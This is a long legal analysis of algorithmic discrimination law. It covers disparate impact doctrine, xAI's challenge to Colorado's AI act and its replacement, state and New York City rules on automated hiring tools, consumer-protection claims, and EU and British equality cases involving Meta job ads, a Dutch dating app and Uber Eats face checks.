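| What the employer does | Does an applicant's own race affect the result? | Who has lost a result? | Likely legal position |
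| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the fairer of two equally accurate models before use | No | Nobody | Probably lawful, but the Justice Department's theory would forbid it |
| Retrains a model, giving more weight to records of successful Black employees | No, though race affects the training | Nobody, if it does this before use | Disputed |
| Cancels results after scoring applicants | No | Applicants who did well | Unlawful without strong evidence that keeping them would create liability |
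| Sets a lower cutoff for one group | Yes | People in the other group who score between the two cutoffs | Unlawful for job-related tests |

Banks and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which an employer narrows the gap by retraining its model or accepting a less accurate one. They think a court could find either step discriminatory under *Ricci*. They oppose that result but expect the current Court's reasoning to lead to it. The insurer's choice is easier to defend because it doesn't reduce accuracy.

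*Callais* itself gives employers a reason to consider fairer models. The Court said that if a state's computer produces numerous maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects all of them and cannot give a legitimate reason, the inference of a racial motive is strong. An insurer that trains many equally accurate models and keeps the one with the largest racial gap would invite the same inference if it could not explain its choice. But the Court also barred plaintiffs from using race as a criterion when they draw alternative maps. If judges extended that rule to hiring, an applicant's expert might have to produce alternative models without using race and compare their selection rates only afterward.

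### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado was the first place to face this kind of constitutional challenge over AI discrimination. A 2024 state law, due to take effect on June 30, 2026, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." On April 9, 2026, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims, two of them about speech.

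xAI's main speech claim is that developing a model is an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI says it built Grok to follow evidence and reason, and that the law would force it to retrain the model to repeat Colorado's opinions about racial justice. It relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. That comparison is reasonable when Grok writes an essay, but less persuasive when an employer uses Grok to rank résumés. The ranking is part of a hiring decision, and Title VII applies to hiring decisions even when they are expressed in words.

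The second speech claim challenges the disclosure rule, which required developers to publish how they look for and reduce bias. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments can require businesses to include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertising. xAI argues that these disclosures are not advertising, and that they are controversial because researchers disagree about dozens of ways to measure bias. It cites *Mobley v. Workday* as evidence of the controversy, and adds that Colorado could test the models and publish the results itself. This claim is stronger than the first because a published report is plainly speech. However, a model's selection rates are facts, even if people disagree about what they mean.

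xAI also argues that the law was too vague. It says that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" lacked adequate definitions, which left the attorney general free to decide what they meant while companies risked penalties of $20,000 per violation. But the same complaint states without hesitation that Grok is a high-risk system, because people and businesses use it to make what the law calls "consequential decisions." It adds that human resources staff can use Grok to screen résumés. That statement could help a rejected applicant who wants to show that xAI knew employers might use its model this way.

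Two more claims concern business outside Colorado. The law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI could have faced liability if a clinic in another state used Grok to treat a visitor from Denver. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed states to pass laws with large effects elsewhere, but it distinguished these from laws that directly regulate transactions in other states. xAI has a fair point about the clinic, though a court could exempt such cases rather than strike down the whole law.

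xAI's last claim is that the law violated equal protection. The law exempted the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argues that Colorado was banning discrimination while exempting the kind it favored.

The federal government joined this challenge on April 24, when a judge let it intervene under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers equal protection cases of general public importance. The Justice Department (2026) objected both to the exemption and to the law's basic requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, said such laws force companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology." In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the government predicted that companies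 would adjust their systems until disparities disappeared and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

The objection to the exemption has some force. An employer that showed a job ad only to Black users might have qualified for it, and after *Students for Fair Admissions* a state would struggle to defend a rule that permits this. But the exemption covered widening a pool, for example by recruiting at a historically Black college. It did not cover choosing people from the pool, so an employer could not have used it to hire by race. A court could also have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the law.

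The objection to preventing unintentional disparities goes much further, because it is the three-premise argument applied to a state. It is also hard to reconcile with xAI's own case. xAI told the court that Colorado's law had little benefit because Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and other federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes," but the Justice Department is trying to end much of that prohibition.

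The court has not had to choose between these arguments because Colorado, xAI and the federal government agreed to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved their agreement on April 27 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). xAI plans to ask for a preliminary injunction against the law. Until 14 days after the court rules on that request, companies can violate the law without risking an investigation or a penalty from the attorney general. The order's wording is not limited to xAI, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) treated the order as a pause of the whole law.

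In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* notes that the new version drops the duty of reasonable care, on which much of xAI's complaint depended. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* concludes that some or all of the claims may now be moot, meaning a court ruling on them would have no practical effect.

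The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules for it before then. He published draft rules in August and planned a hearing for October 26, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to request its injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. It had not filed the request by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. No court has ruled on the merits of xAI's or the Justice Department's claims.

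Colorado may have given up more than it expected, because the order also covers a replacement law from the same legislative session. If the attorney general adopted final rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file. If the court then took three months to decide, companies could violate the new law until late April, and the state could never penalize them for it. If xAI accepts the new law and files nothing, Colorado will probably have to ask the court to end the pause.

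### What would follow for Title VII and the Fair Housing Act

If the Supreme Court accepted the equal protection argument, it could strike down or reinterpret disparate impact liability. Banks and colleagues think it might do what it did in *Callais*, keeping a statute's disparate impact provision but reading it to require intentional discrimination.

If the Court struck down liability for racial impact, the woman the insurer rejected would have to prove that someone at the insurer or the software company meant to discriminate. If it reinterpreted Title VII instead, her statistics could still help support a strong inference of intent, especially if the insurer had refused an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap. The race claims against Workday would be hard to sustain either way, because Judge Lin has already dismissed the plaintiffs' claims of intentional discrimination.

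Title VII would be harder to reinterpret because Congress wrote disparate impact into its text. This gives it some protection, but the word "results" in the Voting Rights Act did not prevent the decision in *Callais*.

The Fair Housing Act is more exposed, because impact claims under it depend on *Inclusive Communities*. Three of the five justices in that majority have since left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain. The Court could overrule the decision by reading the Act differently, without deciding a constitutional question. But it is usually reluctant to overturn its interpretation of a statute, since Congress can correct a mistake by amending the law.

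Title VII and Section 1981, not the equal protection clause, determine whether a private employer may pick a model because it has a smaller racial gap. The Court could end disparate impact liability and still allow employers to choose models this way, relying on what it wrote in *Ricci* about designing tests. If it ended that liability and did not allow such choices, an insurer that discovered a racial disparity would have a legal reason to leave it alone and none to fix it. Many companies would probably stop measuring disparities. Banks and colleagues warn that the Court's approach threatens institutions' ability to "police themselves."

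Claims about other characteristics would mostly survive. Courts apply strict scrutiny to classifications by race and national origin, a less demanding test to those by sex, and a lenient one to those by age or disability. An employer therefore runs little constitutional risk by considering how its software affects older or disabled applicants. The 15,000 people in the age case against Workday could continue their claims, and employers would still have to justify criteria that screen out disabled people. The rejected applicant, who is 52 and Black, could still challenge the score for its effect on older people but not for its effect on Black people.

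## State law and consumer protection as substitutes

People whom federal agencies no longer help may still have a claim under state law. Title VII allows such claims because it displaces a state discrimination law only if that law requires or permits something Title VII forbids. States and cities have taken three approaches to AI. New Jersey and New York apply their general civil rights acts to software, California and Illinois have added duties specific to AI to theirs, and Colorado and New York City require companies to disclose or audit what their systems do.

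### State civil rights acts

In December 2025, New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules use a three-step test much like the one in federal housing cases. They apply to jobs, housing, credit, contracts and businesses open to the public, a wider range than federal law covers. If a bank's voice assistant misunderstands a Black customer's dialect, she may therefore have a disparate impact claim in New Jersey that she lacks under Section 1981.

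The same month, New York amended its Human Rights Law so that a practice's discriminatory effect can establish a violation without proof of motive. New York judges had often accepted such claims already, but they tended to follow federal cases. Under the amendment, the state claim would survive even if the Supreme Court read Title VII to require intent. It might not survive a ruling that disparate impact liability violates equal protection, because the Equal Protection Clause binds the states directly.

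California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, cover software that makes or helps make decisions such as whom to hire or promote. They count a company as an employer's agent if it performs the employer's traditional functions, including through software. This definition supports the California claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. To measure a disparity, an expert may need the data that these systems use and produce. The regulations require employers to keep that data for four years, whereas federal rules require them to keep hiring records for one year.

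Illinois's House Bill 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline. The text mentions employees but not applicants, and courts have split over the same wording in the federal age discrimination law. Excluding applicants would make little sense here, though, because the same provision lists recruitment and hiring. The law also has no business necessity defense. Judges may well add one, because without it an employer could be liable for using an accurate test of skills the job requires.

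| State law | Who may enforce it | What an employer's own testing counts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey's impact rules | Injured person, directly in court; the state | Evidence that a practice is necessary or that no better alternative exists |
| New York's amendment | Injured person, directly in court; the state | Much the same |
| California's regulations | Injured person, after a complaint to the Civil Rights Department; the department | Evidence for or against the employer |
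| Illinois's HB 3773 | Injured person, after a charge to the Department of Human Rights; the state | No stated role |

California has the most developed rules on testing. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what the results were, and how the employer responded. An employer that finds a disparity and fixes it is therefore better off than one that finds it and does nothing. But to get credit for its tests, the employer has to disclose them and so give up the privilege that Workday relied on. It is less clear what happens to an employer that keeps its tests secret, because the regulations let a court count a lack of evidence of testing against the employer, while California's evidence code forbids courts to draw conclusions from a claim of privilege.

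### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, mainly regulates what companies tell people. The legislature dropped the duties to use reasonable care, run risk management programs and complete annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*).

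| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty |
| Assessing the system | Annual impact assessments by most deployers | None |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public posting is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | The main reasons, including the AI's contribution | A description of the decision and the AI's role, within 30 days |
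| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Indemnity clauses | Not addressed | Void if they cover a company's own discrimination |

The new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision about a job, home, loan or other important service, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts the insurance business of insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms, but not their hiring. The woman whom the insurance company rejected would therefore be covered if she had applied in Colorado after January 1.

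The insurer would have to tell her within 30 days that a score had contributed to her rejection. If she asked, it would have to name the product, its version and its developer, and describe the kinds and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer had supplied this information. She could correct a wrong employment date, but not the score itself. A human reviewer would need the authority to overturn the decision and would have to look at the primary evidence, presumably including her résumé, rather than simply accept the software's result.

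She would learn who had scored her but not how the software had treated other applicants, and the credit-reporting rights that applicants are claiming against Eightfold have the same limit. The old law's impact assessments would have covered the risk of discrimination against groups, but she could not have relied on them either, because companies would have had to show them only to the attorney general.

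The attorney general's rules will determine how many decisions the law covers. Seyfarth explains that under the August draft, a score is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome matched it. The employer could rebut this by showing that a person had used independent judgment. That would put the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records. In the Meta layoffs case, by contrast, the workers had no evidence to contradict the company's account.

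Businesses want narrower rules and more time. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and Crenshaw fairly points out that this statement does not bind the office later. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's suit could also delay the law's start date.

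The law exempts a general-purpose chatbot that answers people's questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. A developer can therefore avoid most duties by adopting such a policy. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway probably isn't exempt, because the exemption is lost if "a person" intends that use, and the employer does.

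Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year, on the assumption that the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the funding is still very small for a statute that covers employers, landlords and lenders across the state.

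The liability provisions may matter more to the rejected applicant. They state that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under Colorado's existing civil rights laws for a decision its software influenced, if the customer used the software as the developer intended. The applicant could cite this to sue the developer without first proving that it was the employer's agent. The developer would answer that the law creates no new private right of action, so the applicant must still show that the older civil rights act covers the developer.

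Courts must divide fault between the two companies, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. If a court found the insurer 40% at fault and the developer 60%, an indemnity clause could not make the insurer pay the developer's share. Both companies may still buy liability insurance. However, unless existing law makes each company liable for the whole judgment, a plaintiff who sues only the insurer might recover only 40% of her losses.

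California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions, which are separate from the employment regulations and take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules apply only to larger or data-intensive businesses, and only when software makes a decision without real human involvement. Colorado's law applies to businesses of any size and covers software that only assists with a decision. But Californians get a stronger right, since they can sometimes opt out of the automated decision altogether. An employer does not have to offer this opt-out for a hiring tool that only assesses ability and works without unlawful discrimination.

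### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit each year before using certain automated hiring tools. They must publish a summary of selection rates or scores by race and sex, and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation. The law does not prohibit using a tool because of its audit results, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability.

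Few employers appear to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer has no covered tool or is ignoring the law.

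New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

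Local Law 144 also gives employers a reason not to publish their audits. An audit that shows a low adverse impact ratio could help a rejected applicant write a complaint, and that complaint may cost the employer far more than a small fine. Colorado's new law avoids this problem by not requiring disparity figures, but the public learns less as a result.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission's decision to give up discrimination claims under its unfairness power did not affect similar state statutes. All fifty states have a law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices, commonly called a UDAP law. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all of these laws let consumers sue, though seven states exempt most lenders and twenty-one exempt insurance companies.

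In July 2025, Massachusetts used its UDAP law against Earnest, a student lender. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting model for disparate impact. When people applied to refinance loans, the model considered the average default rate at their college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models, and report to the attorney general on its compliance.

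A college's default rate may help predict repayment, but a lender that uses it holds a borrower responsible for her former classmates' defaults. Because Earnest settled, no judge decided whether this was unfair. The attorney general also relied on fair lending law, so the case does not show that a UDAP claim would succeed on its own. Judge Kelley dismissed a claim under the same Massachusetts statute in the SafeRent case.

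Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a different test from disparate impact, although regulators have treated the two as similar. The unfairness test, which the FTC applied to Rite Aid, weighs a practice's benefits against its harm and gives lenders no separate business necessity defense. Applicants cannot change their race and usually cannot see how a model works, which weakens any argument by a lender that they could have avoided the harm by going elsewhere.

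The main difference concerns alternatives. Suppose a lender could replace its model with one that has a smaller racial gap but is slightly less accurate. Gillis and colleagues translate the two tests into rules for deciding whether the new model is an acceptable replacement:

disparate impact: accuracy loss ≤ T

unfairness: accuracy loss ≤ c × reduction in the gap

T is the largest loss of accuracy a court would tolerate, and is set at up to 2 percentage points. The number c is how many points of accuracy a model may lose for each point by which it narrows the gap, and is varied from 0.25 to 1. A model that loses 3 points of accuracy and narrows the gap by 8 would fail the disparate impact rule because its loss exceeds 2 points. It would pass the unfairness rule if c were 0.5, which allows a loss of 4 points, but not if c were 0.25, which allows only 2.

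The researchers tested how often the rules disagree by training 250 to 464 models on each of three public datasets: American incomes from 1994, German credit records, and mortgage applications from Boston. They measured the gap as the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions, and compared alternatives with a baseline model that a lender might have chosen.

| Dataset | Alternative to the baseline model | Acceptable under disparate impact? | Acceptable under unfairness? |
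| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomes | Gap falls 0.75 points, with up to 1 point less accuracy | Yes, unless T is very small | No |
| German credit | Gap nearly disappears, with 4.5 points less accuracy | No | Yes, at some exchange rates |
| Boston mortgages | Smaller gap and higher accuracy | Yes | Yes |

Under the disparate impact rule, even trivial improvements can qualify if they are cheap, whereas the unfairness rule can justify expensive ones if they help enough people. The tests may also have different thresholds. In the German data, if disparate impact law applied at a gap of 10 points and the unfairness test at 15, the baseline model would need justification only under disparate impact law.

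The researchers acknowledge that these results depend on their assumptions. No court has adopted an exchange rate, and the researchers counted only accuracy as a benefit. A judge who also counted cheaper or faster loans might find that the benefits of almost any model outweighed its harm. Giving up accuracy to narrow a racial gap also carries a legal risk under *Ricci*.

The ban on deception covers harms that disparate impact law usually does not. If a mortgage company's chatbot misstates a borrower's repayment terms, she may have a claim regardless of her race, and she does not need data about other borrowers. A warning that AI can make mistakes may not protect the company. Gillis and colleagues cite an FTC case against FleetCor, a fuel card company, in which a judge held that tiny disclaimers did not correct the overall impression its ads created.

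UDAP laws are a poor substitute in employment. They mostly protect people who buy or borrow, and Massachusetts courts do not apply the state's UDAP law to ordinary disputes between workers and employers. The woman who applied for a job at the insurer would probably get nothing under a UDAP law, although she might if she had instead applied for a policy in a state that does not exempt insurers.

### The proposed AI Civil Rights Act

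A federal statute could give people in every state the protection that now depends on where they live. Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced it in December 2025. It would bar developers and deployers from offering or using algorithms that discriminate, including through disparate impact, in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It would also require independent evaluations before and after companies put a system into use. The FTC, state attorneys general and injured people could all enforce it.

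The bill would let job applicants sue a developer without arguing that it was an employer's agent, and borrowers would no longer depend on a disputed reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The evaluations would also produce evidence about whole groups, which Colorado's new law does not produce.

Businesses can object that outside evaluations are expensive, especially for small developers, and that existing statutes already forbid discrimination. The second objection is weak while federal agencies refuse to enforce much of that law. The bill's reliance on disparate impact is a more serious problem, because the bill would face the same equal protection challenge as Title VII. Its private right of action also matters in practice, because the FTC's present leaders would be unlikely to bring such cases. Neither chamber of Congress has passed the bill.

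### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress has spent more effort on proposals to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to limit state laws that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but did not succeed.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Marmor and colleagues note that the order singled out Colorado's 2024 law as "excessive State regulation." The administration still has to persuade a court or Congress to override state laws. It joined xAI's suit, but the court has not ruled on the merits.

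No federal statute now overrides state AI laws as a group. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would block state laws on AI development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

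If Congress passes a law preempting state AI laws, its wording will determine which state protections survive. A ban on state laws about AI development would threaten Colorado's documentation duties for developers more than its required notices to rejected applicants. New Jersey's and New York's disparate-impact rules would be safer, because they apply to an employer's practices whether or not it uses software. The administration could still argue that Title VII displaces those rules by forbidding employers to do what the states require. That argument would succeed only if a court accepted that avoiding a disparate impact is itself intentional discrimination.

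## Equality law in Europe, Britain and South Korea

Europe has no close counterpart to the constitutional argument that threatens disparate impact in the United States. European Union (EU) directives require member states to prohibit indirect discrimination in their own laws, and Britain kept a similar rule when it left the EU. Each member state must also have an equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. Several of these bodies have ruled on algorithms, although many cannot order a company to change anything.

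### Indirect discrimination and the burden of proof

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organization using it cannot justify it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) notes that researchers often equate it with disparate impact, and direct discrimination with disparate treatment. The first comparison is close, but the second can mislead because direct discrimination does not require intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British council let people swim free from the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Britain's highest court held that this was direct discrimination against a 61-year-old man, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners.

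| Question | United States (Title VII) | EU and British law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a claim of worse treatment require intent? | Yes | No |
| What must the worker show first in an impact case? | That a particular practice causes a disparity | Facts that suggest a disadvantage; statistics help but are not always necessary |
| What justifies the practice? | Job relatedness and business necessity | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |
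| Who deals with less discriminatory alternatives? | The worker must prove one | The employer must show that its practice was necessary despite them |
| Can the worker get damages for distress without proof of intent? | No | Yes in Britain; elsewhere it depends on national law |

Under the EU directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. This helps when nobody outside a company knows how its system works. In the *Danfoss* case (1989), a Danish union showed that men at a company earned 6.85% more than women on average, but the workers could not tell how the company set individual pay. The EU's Court of Justice held that an employer with such an opaque system must prove that it does not discriminate.

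The rule does not give job applicants a right to the employer's records. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she was not entitled to that information, but that the company's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it. So if the woman the insurer rejected had applied in Germany, its silence about its scoring system could have helped her case.

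British claimants also do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants from ethnic minorities passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court let their claim proceed. This rule is useful to people challenging a model that even its developer may struggle to explain.

### Facebook's job ads

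Global Witness, a London campaign group, bought Facebook ads for real jobs in six countries, according to the television station KVIA. Men saw 90.9% of the ads for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for jobs such as preschool teacher, as reported in MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a woman was about a tenth as likely as a man to see an ad for a mechanic's job.

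In 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On February 18, 2025, the Institute decided that the tests were enough to presume indirect sex discrimination, even though the complainants did not know how the algorithm worked, and that Meta had failed to rebut the presumption. According to MediaLaws, Meta had acknowledged that gender data could be part of the algorithm and did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm.

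Meta's acknowledgment raises the question of whether this was direct discrimination, which a company usually cannot justify. The complainants won without having to settle that question. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that biased algorithms involve direct discrimination more often than lawyers have assumed.

Global Witness brought a similar complaint in France with two women's organizations. On October 10, 2025, the Defender of Rights, the French equality body, found that Meta's system indirectly discriminated against users by treating them differently because of their gender, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Defender recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. Meta replied that it disagreed and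 was "assessing" its options, as quoted in NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

Neither decision is binding. The Dutch Institute issues opinions. If a company ignores a recommendation, the French Defender can publish a special report about the company but cannot fine it. Meta's American settlements did require changes, but no court decided whether Meta had discriminated.

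### A dating app that reported itself

*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) analyzes a case that the Dutch dating app Breeze brought about itself. After some users complained that they saw too little ethnic diversity, Breeze checked and suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. It asked the Institute whether it was allowed to correct this.

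Breeze's algorithm had no access to photos or data on ethnicity. It learned from profile texts and from whom users liked, and it favored people with a high predicted chance of a match. Suppose 80% of users have light skin, and everyone likes 30% of the profiles from their own group and 20% of the others. If the app showed profiles at random, 28% of viewers would like a light-skinned user's profile and 22% would like a dark-skinned user's. The gap is only six points, but Breeze shows each person a handful of profiles a day, and an algorithm that fills those places with the most popular people could show dark-skinned users to almost no one.

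In September 2023 the Institute concluded that this was indirect discrimination and that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent it. A company may not offer some customers a worse service, even though app users may choose dates by ethnicity. The Institute relied on weak evidence, accepting Breeze's assumptions without statistics. It did not decide whether Breeze could justify the disadvantage, because Breeze had not tried to. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think Breeze could have justified it by showing that it had looked for fairer algorithms and found none that worked.

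The Institute reasoned that the remedy is not positive discrimination, because raising dark-skinned users' chances in order to remove a disadvantage gives them a more equal position, not a privileged one. The U.S. Justice Department takes nearly the opposite view of employers that choose a model to reduce a racial gap.

That question is not settled for the whole EU. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite research by Weerts and colleagues, who expect courts to treat corrections to algorithms as quotas, which the Court of Justice allows only under strict conditions. Weerts and colleagues think courts should instead follow the Institute's approach when a company is fixing bias already in its system. Their view makes sense for Breeze, but it depends on measuring the original bias, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a correction removes a disadvantage or creates one for somebody else.

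### Software that failed to recognize faces

A student at the Free University in Amsterdam complained that exam-monitoring software had not recognized her face properly because of her dark skin. In December 2022 the Dutch Institute found her evidence strong enough to presume discrimination. This shifted the burden of proof to the university, which had ten weeks to disprove it, according to Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate*. The university showed that the software had not disadvantaged her more than light-skinned students, and the Institute rejected her discrimination claim in October 2023.

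A similar dispute arose in Britain, where Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in 2019. From March 2020, couriers had to take selfies to log in to the Uber Eats app, which checked them using Microsoft software. The app repeatedly failed to recognize Manjang, who is Black, and in 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches." Microsoft had admitted that its software was less accurate for ethnic minorities, according to HR Magazine's *Uber Eats driver wins payout for racially biased AI checks*.

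Repeated checks can turn a small difference in accuracy into a large difference in who loses work. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1% of selfies from white couriers and 3% from Black couriers, and the company removes anyone with three or more failures in 100 checks. If each failure is independent, about 8% of white couriers would lose their accounts, compared with about 58% of Black couriers, who would be seven times as likely to be removed.

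Manjang sued in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimization (punishing someone for complaining about discrimination). A couriers' union and Britain's equality body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), funded his case, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Uber tried to have the claim dismissed but failed. The tribunal had scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024, but the parties settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

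Uber Eats had reinstated Manjang, and he still worked for it when the case ended, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The settlement binds only the parties, and no tribunal decided whether the software was biased. Uber would probably have defended the checks by citing its licensing obligations, which Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* gives as the reason for them. Verifying identity is a legitimate aim, so the harder question would have been whether Uber needed to remove couriers when a person could compare the photos.

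### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives equality bodies a way to get evidence about high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools used in hiring and education. Article 77 originally let them demand a company's documentation directly. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, changed the procedure, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows:

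1. The equality body asks the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, for information or documents it needs for its work.
2. The authority must provide them without undue delay, and must get them from the developer or deployer if necessary.
3. If the documents do not show whether the system violated equality law, the body can ask for a technical test. The authority has to organize it and closely involve the body.

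The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* criticizes equality bodies' loss of direct access to documents. A slow regulator could hold up an investigation. But the new wording covers "any information or documentation," not only documents. A regulator with technical staff may also get better answers from a developer than a small equality body.

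The power to request a test could be more valuable than the documents, because an outsider cannot run thousands of applications through an employer's private scoring system. Global Witness was able to test Facebook because anyone can buy an ad there.

The Act would have helped in only some of these disputes:

| Software | Does the Act list it as high-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Delivery of targeted job ads | Yes |
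| Monitoring students for cheating in exams | Yes |
| Checking a worker's identity from a selfie | Not as biometric software; possibly if it decides who loses work |
| Matching people on a dating app | No |

Article 77 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the Omnibus postponed most duties for these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. Until then, developers don't have to check training data for bias or write the technical documentation that equality bodies would want to read. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An equality body that asks about a hiring tool today may therefore find that the developer never had to create the documents.

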